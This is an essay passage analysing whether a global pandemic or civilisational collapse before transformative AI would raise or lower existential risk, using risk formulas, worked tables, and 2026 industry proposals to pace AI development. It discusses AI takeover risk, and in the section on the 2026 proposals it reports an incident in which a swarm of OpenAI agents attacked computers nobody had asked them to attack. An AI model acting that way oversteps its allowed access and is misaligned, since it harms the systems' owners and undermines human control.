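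Survivors with no coal nearby could smelt metal with charcoal, as some steelmakers in Brazil do. Forests would grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two. Later, a growing population would want that land for food again, and wood would become expensive, as it did in Elizabethan England.

All this supports a return to something like the nineteenth century, but AI needs much more. Rodriguez reports that researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would need about 175,000 such windmills. Solar panels wouldn't be a short cut because, as Dartnell explains, they need silicon about as pure as that in computer chips, which only a society that already had advanced industry and plenty of energy could make.

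A society might rebuild steam engines and electric light but advance no further. If it stagnated permanently, it would never face an AI takeover, but that would be an existential catastrophe too. Rodriguez and Dartnell give fairly good reasons to think permanent stagnation is unlikely after one collapse. Rodriguez is less sure that the resources would last through many collapses. MacAskill has argued for leaving fossil fuels in the ground partly so that survivors of a disaster could use them.

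### What earlier collapses were like

Luke Kemp, who researches collapse at Cambridge, is more pessimistic about a modern collapse than about past ones. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he said that ordinary people were often better off after past collapses. Skeletons from after the fall of the western Roman Empire are taller and have fewer bone lesions and cavities. Wages rose because workers were scarce. People also ate more meat once they no longer had to grow so much grain for taxes, and they had escaped an extremely unequal empire.

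Kemp doesn't expect survivors of a future collapse to fare as well. In the Burlington Gazette interview *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he says that past collapses were regional, whereas one today would bring down a single global economy and be disastrous for everyone. Penguin Random House's summary of his book *Goliath's Curse* adds that such a collapse would probably last a long time. When Rome fell, a peasant in Spain might have noticed little beyond a change in who collected taxes, but people who depend on supermarkets and tap water would notice a collapse immediately.

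Kemp and Rodriguez could both be right, since a collapse could be very long and terrible but still end. Kemp's work is more useful for what it suggests about the society that would follow. He argues that rulers gain power where food is easy to see, steal and store, where a small group can monopolise the best weapons, and where people can't easily leave.

A pandemic that killed 90% of people would leave a lot of empty land, so survivors could easily move away from a would-be ruler. But that ruler could seize the grain left in silos and the guns left in army bases. Any freedom the survivors had might not last anyway. As population and industry grew back, land would fill up and weapons would become harder for ordinary people to match, long before anyone could build advanced AI.

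### Whether today is a lucky draw

MacAskill expects worse institutions mainly because of regression to the mean. In his essay for Forethought, he describes today's level of democracy as "fairly contingent", meaning that history could easily have gone another way. A student who gets an unusually high mark in one exam will probably get a lower one in the next, because the high mark was partly luck. If today's level of democracy is also partly luck, a society that started again should be less democratic on average.

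Suppose someone scored every possible history for the quality of its values and institutions, and the average was 40 out of 100 while today's world scored 70. A rebuilt society that inherited nothing from today would have an expected score of 40, and one that inherited two-thirds of today's 30-point advantage would have an expected score of 60. The expected score is below 70 unless the whole advantage survives or society improves further during the recovery.

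It is hard to say how much of today's advantage is luck. Fascism may have come close to winning. But prosperity and education may push societies towards democracy, in which case a society rich enough to build AI would probably already be democratic. China is an obvious exception. Today's advantage is also easy to exaggerate. By Kemp's figures, 5.7 billion people now live under autocracies, and about 45 countries are becoming more autocratic, compared with 18 that are becoming more democratic.

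Survivors would also have an advantage over people in a rerun of history from 1000 BC, because they would start with the moral beliefs of the 2020s and would probably teach their children that slavery is wrong. If the recovery took 50 years, comparing it to a fresh draw would be misleading, because grandparents could describe elections they had voted in. The comparison would be much more accurate if the recovery took 3,000 years.

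### The challenge to the regression argument

In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) answers MacAskill and Beckstead point by point. OscarD considers a nuclear war that begins because one country is losing the race to superintelligence. The bombs and a nuclear winter leave fewer than a billion people alive. OscarD concludes that nobody should be confident that values and institutions would be worse afterwards. But several of the arguments depend on the cause of the collapse, so we need to check whether they also hold for a pandemic.

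The clearest example is OscarD's argument from geography, which does not carry over from nuclear war to a pandemic because a pandemic has no targets and makes no soot. OscarD thinks democracies would survive a nuclear war better than average because Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa are unusually democratic, are far from likely targets and would suffer less from soot.

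Australia and New Zealand would still have some advantages, because they are islands and export food. But a dictatorship can also close its borders, as North Korea did in January 2020. Open countries with busy airports might have the disease before they knew it existed.

Kemp gives a reason unrelated to geography for expecting democracies to cope. He cites research by Peter Peregrine, who found that more inclusive societies better withstood past changes in climate, and a large modern study that found democracies more resilient to natural disasters. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of Kemp's book, reports a similar pattern in the wider literature. This is modest support, since natural disasters and changes in climate are very different from a disease that kills most people everywhere.

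OscarD's next argument applies equally well to a pandemic. If many isolated communities survive, whether the first to reindustrialise is a democracy matters more than how many of them are democracies, because that community might dominate the rest. OscarD expects the first to reindustrialise to be democratic, since inclusive political institutions seem to help long-run growth.

But Acemoglu and Robinson, the economists behind that theory, accept that elite-run countries can do well while catching up, and a rebuilding society would be catching up almost the whole time. It would have books and machines that showed what to build, so it would need less of the free experimentation that open societies are best at. The Soviet Union industrialised quickly under a brutal dictatorship by copying technology from other countries.

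Britain was not a democracy in the modern sense when it became the first country to industrialise. Only a small minority could vote, and it ruled a large empire without the consent of its subjects. Even if the first industrial power after a collapse governed itself well, it might treat everyone else badly.

OscarD also tried to estimate how often democracy appears without outside influence, using the AI model Claude to list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. After a quick check of the unclear cases, OscarD counted about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, Tlaxcala in Mexico, and the Iroquois. OscarD calls this weak evidence, but expects that at least one of a few dozen independent communities would develop some democratic features.

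That expectation is reasonable. If each of the 36 communities had a 4 in 74 chance of being a democracy, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one was. But a single community might industrialise first, and any particular community would have only about a 5% chance of being a democracy. Even if being a democracy made a community ten times as likely to industrialise first, the first to do so would be a democracy only about 36% of the time.

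The 4 in 74 figure is probably too low for survivors who had heard of democracy. OscarD argues that if reindustrialising took tens or hundreds of years, countries such as Australia and New Zealand would remember democracy and might want it back. This argument holds for a pandemic if the recovery is fairly quick. It would be much weaker over the thousands of years in Rodriguez's slower scenarios, as OscarD acknowledges.

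The last argument is about who survives. Ruthless people might do better in the first weeks by looting, but OscarD thinks that within a few years communities that cooperate would do better. That makes sense for a nuclear winter, when neighbours can help one another find food. In a pandemic, however, people who turned strangers away would be more likely to survive than people who nursed the sick. Cooperation would become an advantage again once the disease had passed and people had to bring in harvests. But people might still cooperate only within their own communities, and communities that were hostile to outsiders would be badly suited to agreeing on limits to AI.

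OscarD and MacAskill disagree less than they seem to. OscarD thinks a rebuilt civilisation would probably be democratic, though on average less so than today's, and expects its values to be about as good. MacAskill expects worse values but admits his case is not very strong. After a pandemic, OscarD's best remaining argument is that cultural memory would help survivors rebuild good institutions. This makes such institutions fairly likely if recovery takes a few generations, but if it takes millennia, any prediction is close to a guess.

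### Getting stuck on the way back

David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after global catastrophes, replied that worse values after a collapse could do lasting harm even if they would eventually have improved. A rebuilding world might be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian government that never ended. The worse values could also become locked in if they shaped the first advanced AI.

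Lock-in is less of a worry if recovery is slow, since the harsh years after the pandemic might be long past by the time anyone built AI. But a later period could be harsh too, because the century in which a society industrialises is often violent, and AI could arrive at the end of it.

Global totalitarianism would also be more likely late in the recovery than early. No ruler could control scattered villages across several continents without radios, weapons and transport. Kemp points out that the first pharaohs knew very little about their subjects, while a modern state or technology company can know people's income, searches and politics. He fears a future in which a small elite uses AI, surveillance and automated weapons to control everyone else. He is describing a danger in today's world, so a collapse would add to it only if it made such an elite more likely.

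A collapse might give one country a very long lead. Today several countries and companies are close together in AI development. After a collapse, the first society to regain heavy industry could be decades ahead of the rest and conquer them before they caught up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model implies that such a lead would lower the risk of an AI takeover. But it would raise the risk that one government ruled for ever.

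### A second attempt

The survivors' descendants would know that an earlier civilisation had come close to transformative AI. Matt Putz, one of MacAskill's commenters, thought this knowledge would radically change how people governed the technology and could make the problem easier the second time.

Putz had in mind a civilisation that had built human-level AI before it fell. After the kind of pandemic considered here, people would have weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. They would know that powerful AI was possible, but a disease would have destroyed the old world, and they would know of the danger from AI only through its researchers' warnings.

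Even so, a rebuilding society could know about transformative AI generations before it could make a computer chip, and could write laws and treaties while nobody had anything to gain by breaking them. But rivals would also know what to aim for. After 1945 everyone knew that an atomic bomb would work. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested one in 1949, while countries did not agree on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968.

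Some survivors might reject advanced technology altogether. Rodriguez doubts this would last, because every group would have to reject it. Rodriguez also could think of no technology that the whole world had banned without a substitute. For example, after most countries banned lasers that blind people permanently, developers made lasers that blind people temporarily. A ban on advanced AI alone would be easier to accept, since people could still have tractors and medicine, but it would still fail if one country secretly built AI and gained a decisive advantage.

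MacAskill gives reasons to expect either outcome. The second attempt could be more dangerous if government was worse, if resources were scarcer, or if people inherited dangerous technology without the habits that had kept it safe. It could be less dangerous if the catastrophe had frightened people into building more cautious institutions, or if they knew what had gone wrong before. It would also matter how much alignment research survived.

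MacAskill thinks the answer depends largely on whether today's society is handling AI unusually well or badly. He expects a second attempt to be riskier because he thinks today's society is on course to do unusually well, though he calls that "a low bar". To illustrate, he supposes that the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is 5% the first time and 20% the second. But he remains unsure overall whether a catastrophe would raise or lower later risks.

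A pessimist using the same reasoning would reach the opposite answer. If an average civilisation had a 50% chance of losing control of AI and today's had a 90% chance, starting again would probably help. Historians can at least compare today's world with dozens of earlier societies on democracy, but they can't do the same for AI because no other civilisation has tried to build it.

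## Weighing the effects together, with worked numbers

Whether a pandemic would raise or lower the risk from AI depends on how badly the transition was likely to go anyway, what else could go wrong during the delay, how much the extra time helped, and how much damage the world had suffered. Nobody knows these quantities well, but simple arithmetic can show what someone would have to believe to conclude that the pandemic would lower the risk.

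### MacAskill's model of a later setback

MacAskill's draft essay contains a useful starting point, although it concerns a setback that comes after people have survived the AI transition. Let *p* be the chance of existential catastrophe on the first attempt. Let *q* be the chance that a civilisation that survives it later falls back by a century or more. That civilisation has to face the same danger again, so the total risk is

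*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*.

For *p*, MacAskill used Ord's estimate of existential risk from all causes over the next century, about 17%. With *q* at 10%, the second attempt adds 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or 1.4 percentage points, and the total is 18.4%. If setbacks can recur, the total is *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*), or 18.5%. With these inputs, cutting *p* by one percentage point lowers the total about six times as much as cutting *q* by one.

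MacAskill wanted to show that disasters short of extinction matter more for the long run than people assume. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the transition forces people to repeat the transition, and the repeat carries a 10% existential risk, the war adds another 0.5% (5% × 10%) to the existential risk.

If a pandemic comes before transformative AI, people still face only one transition, but the survivors' world attempts it instead of today's world. Suppose every attempt carries a 17% risk. A setback certain to follow a successful transition would raise the total risk to 31%, because people would have to attempt the transition again. The same setback before the transition would leave the risk at 17%. MacAskill's formula therefore gives no reason to think that an early pandemic makes AI more dangerous. Any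 change in risk must come from differences between the two worlds' attempts or from what happens during the delay.

### When the setback comes first

From here on, *p* is the risk from the AI transition alone. A pandemic brings in five more quantities:

- *u*, the chance that civilisation never recovers
- *h*, the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe during the delay
- *D*, the length of the delay in years
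- *a*, the effect of extra time on AI risk (0.9 means that it removes a tenth of the risk)
- *b*, the effect of the damage to the world on AI risk (1.2 means that it adds a fifth)

To come through, the survivors must recover, avoid other existential catastrophes for *D* years, and then handle AI successfully. The total risk with the pandemic is

1 − (1 − *u*) × (1 − *h*)ᴰ × (1 − *p* × *a* × *b*).

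If *u* is 1%, *h* is 0.1% and *D* is 30 years, there is a 3.9% chance that humanity's future is lost before anyone builds transformative AI. These inputs are illustrative, though 0.1% is also the general yearly risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and 30 years is about the shortest delay that a collapse might cause. The pandemic lowers total risk only if a safer transition more than offsets that 3.9% chance.

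| AI risk without the pandemic | *a* × *b* must be below | AI risk must fall to | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 1.1% | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 0.84 | 16.7% | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 0.96 | 48.0% | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 0.995 | 89.6% | 0.4 points |

For the pandemic to help on balance, the survivors would have to remove more than three-quarters of the AI risk if that risk is 5%, but only 4% of it if the risk is 50%. If the risk is below 3.9%, even perfectly safe AI after the pandemic would not make up for the pandemic's harm.

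For people pessimistic about AI, a smaller proportional reduction in AI risk is enough to make the delay good on balance, for two reasons. First, cutting the risk by a tenth removes five percentage points if the risk starts at 50%, but only half a point if it starts at 5%. Second, the dangers of the delay matter less to pessimists, because a catastrophe in that period would destroy a future they think would probably have been lost to AI anyway.

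The formula leaves out a third reason. Multiplying by *b* makes no sense when *p* is near 100%, since a 90% risk can't double, so it is better to double or halve the odds. Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to do either. At a risk of 20%, the odds of catastrophe are 1 to 4. Halving them gives a risk of 11% and doubling them gives 33%, so the average risk rises to 22%. At 90%, the two results are 82% and 95%, and the average falls to 88%. A pessimist could therefore welcome the disruption without any reason to think that it would make people handle AI better.

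But if the damage outweighs the benefit of the extra time, so that *a* × *b* is above 1, the pandemic raises total risk no matter how pessimistic someone is.

### The three sizes of pandemic

The next table uses the earlier best guesses for delay and keeps *h* at 0.1%. The chances of no recovery are again illustrative. The last three columns give thresholds, and the pandemic lowers total risk only if *a* × *b* is below them.

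| Pandemic | No recovery (*u*) | Delay (*D*) | If AI risk is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0% | 6 months | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 4 years | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Collapse | 3% | 100 years | Impossible | 0.44 | 0.86 |

A severe pandemic has the lowest threshold for a net benefit, but a six-month delay can't do much for safety. If AI risk is 20% and the extra time removes 2% of that risk, the pandemic has a net benefit only if the damage to the world adds back less than about 2%. A bitter dispute between the United States and China over the pathogen's origin could easily add more. Safety research could also lose more than it gained, in which case *a* would be above 1 and there would be no benefit to weigh.

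For an extreme pandemic, small changes in the inputs can determine whether the net effect is to lower or raise AI risk. Suppose that risk starts at 20%. If the four-year delay removes a fifth of it and the damage from the pandemic adds a tenth, total risk falls to 18%. If the delay removes only a tenth and the damage adds a fifth, it rises to 22%. The evidence on safety research and past pandemics is not precise enough to distinguish between these two cases.

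A collapse requires the largest drop in AI risk to lower total risk. If AI risk is 20%, it has to fall by more than half. Even if a century of extra time halved it, total risk would still rise unless the rebuilt society was also better able to handle AI than today's. This result depends heavily on *h*. Survivors without working missiles or biology laboratories might be much less able to destroy themselves, at least for the first few decades. With *h* at 0.02%, *a* × *b* only needs to be below 0.79.

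The yearly risk *h* could also be higher than 0.1%. If an extreme pandemic left nuclear-armed rivals on bad terms and raised *h* to 0.5%, the limit at an AI risk of 20% would fall from 0.98 to 0.91.

### Risks that grow with time and risks met once

In the formula, *h* is a danger people face every year, while *p* is one they face once. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called these state risks and step risks. Going faster doesn't reliably reduce a step risk. He compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

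A delay exposes people to state risks for longer, but it also gives them more time to prepare for the step. Someone who worries mostly about nuclear war and engineered diseases should therefore want safe AI sooner, if it would protect people from those threats.

The formula counts every extra year of waiting as added risk from the pandemic, which is fair only if a successful transition would have ended the yearly risk. If nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens stayed just as dangerous afterwards, people would have faced the same danger in those years with or without AI, and the delay would add nothing. MacAskill doubts that aligned AI would quickly make the world safe. Several rival powers might control superintelligent systems, and AI could make biological weapons cheaper while it improved the defences against them. If a successful transition ended only half the yearly risk, a 30-year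 delay would add about 1.5 percentage points of risk, compared with 3 if the transition ended all of it.

AI is also not a pure step risk. People might spend years running powerful systems they only partly understand, and each year would carry some danger. A pandemic that struck during that period and prolonged it could directly increase the risk from AI.

### Slowing AI on purpose

Governments and companies could also delay AI deliberately. In the formula, a slowdown has no chance of causing a permanent collapse, so *u* is zero. If AI risk is 20%, removing less than 1% of that risk is enough for a two-year slowdown to lower total risk. If AI risk is 5%, the slowdown has to remove about 4% of the risk. A two-year slowdown that cut a 20% risk by a tenth would bring total risk down to 18.2%. The favourable case for an extreme pandemic gives nearly the same total risk, but 2.5 billion people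 die in it.

People can also choose when to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. In his view, studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models extremely useful for alignment research, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A pandemic could cause a delay when the extra time would be much less useful.

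Safety researchers could also keep working. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing security issues does not solve alignment, but a company that had just lost a third of its staff could hardly have done this work.

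A slowdown would also harm people who need new medical treatments. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, many people would die because a two-year slowdown delayed their treatments. A pandemic that caused the same delay would lead to these deaths too, on top of those from the disease itself.

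### The proposals of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that people may need the option of slowing down to gain time, that competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone, and that the tools for doing it together don't exist.

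Amodei's September essay went further. He had become convinced that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each AI company, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its safety commitments.
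2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

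In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a managed pace overall. Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he calls infeasible and also undesirable, since AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, *p* depends on what people do, and it is wrong to assume that a delay would change only the date.

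The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14. For a rough estimate of the delay, suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and its research is 20% slower when it has to rely on the previous model. Over two years, 14-day waits would set it back about 17 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would set it back 10 to 15 weeks. Both are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The waits would matter more if AI were about to start improving itself very quickly, which is the danger he has in mind.

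In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen over time, but companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each one. OpenAI proposes these limits partly because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Extra years of alignment research would not remove that danger, so a delay of any kind would be less useful than a lasting limit.

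### Objections to a deliberate slowdown

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's leaders also called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies could use the rules to protect themselves from competitors (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). The risk is real, since a rich company can bear audits and waiting periods more easily than a new one. That is a good reason to apply the rules only to the most capable models, but a weak argument against having any rules.

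Sacks also asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, and *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) endorsed his objection. The objection is partly right, because Anthropic delayed a training run without a law requiring it. But Anthropic waited less than a quarter as long as the shortest period that Amodei, its chief executive, recommends, which suggests that competition limits how far a company will go alone. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

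The hardest objection to a slowdown is that if the most careful countries slowed down and a reckless one caught up, AI would become more dangerous, as the race model implies. In the formula, *b* would be above 1 even without a pandemic. A two-year slowdown that removed a tenth of the risk would do more harm than good if losing the lead raised the risk by more than about a tenth.

A pandemic could also make a deliberate slowdown less likely. Suppose AI risk is 20% without a slowdown and 15% with one, and there is a 40% chance that governments achieve one. AI risk is then 18% overall. If a pandemic made governments so suspicious of each other that this chance fell to 10%, AI risk would rise to 19.5%, before counting any other damage. The extra time from an extreme pandemic would have to remove about a tenth of the risk just to offset this increase and the dangers of the delay.

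### What this means for preventing pandemics

The ordinary case for preventing pandemics doesn't depend on these estimates. Shulman and Thornley make that case with the cost-benefit methods that the United States government already uses for things like road safety. They consider a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

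That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the country pays all the costs immediately and gets all the benefits ten years later. With a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefits are still worth $646 billion. This figure leaves out the benefits to people in other countries. The weakest number is the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by arguing that it is a modest assumption.

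Their argument about pandemics alone needs fewer guesses. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. If such pandemics happen about once a century, a cut of that size would prevent one in five. They put the cost of the pandemic measures at roughly $30 billion a year, so a 0.2-point cut would only just cover it. But the $16 trillion estimate assumed about half as many American deaths as Covid-19 went on to cause, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing anything worse than Covid-19.

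Possible effects on AI hardly change this for people alive today. In the favourable case, an extreme pandemic lowers total existential risk from 20% to 18%. Cutting the chance of such a pandemic by one percentage point would save 25 million lives on average. It would also raise existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 1.7 million deaths if an existential catastrophe kills everyone. The lives saved would be about 15 times the deaths added, even on assumptions chosen to favour the pandemic.

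Concern for future generations can't justify tolerating a pandemic when nobody knows whether it would raise or lower existential risk, and when people can seek the benefits of delay through a deliberate slowdown. Someone who cares mainly about the vast number of people who might live in the future could reject the comparison above, because 0.02 points of existential risk might outweigh 25 million lives. But the sign of that figure depends on *a* and *b*, and in the unfavourable case, preventing the pandemic lowers the risk by the same 0.02 points.

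Measures to help survivors recover are more contentious. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund refuges that could help rebuild civilisation, as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. In the collapse example, with AI risk at 20% before and after, cutting the chance of no recovery from 3% to 1% would lower total risk by about 1.4 points. Tomasik, in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, generally doesn't support such measures. He argues that they would do nothing to prevent the disorder he fears, might make people less careful about avoiding disasters, and would help humanity survive to spread suffering into space.

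Tomasik still rules out supporting a catastrophe, whatever its long-run effects, and thinks people should probably oppose catastrophes when doing so takes very little effort. So many people care deeply about preventing short-term disasters that working against those people would be unwise by any reasonable rule for getting along in society. Supporting a catastrophe would also be a poor way to increase cooperation over AI, because someone with that goal could work on it directly, in ways that other people would be glad to support.
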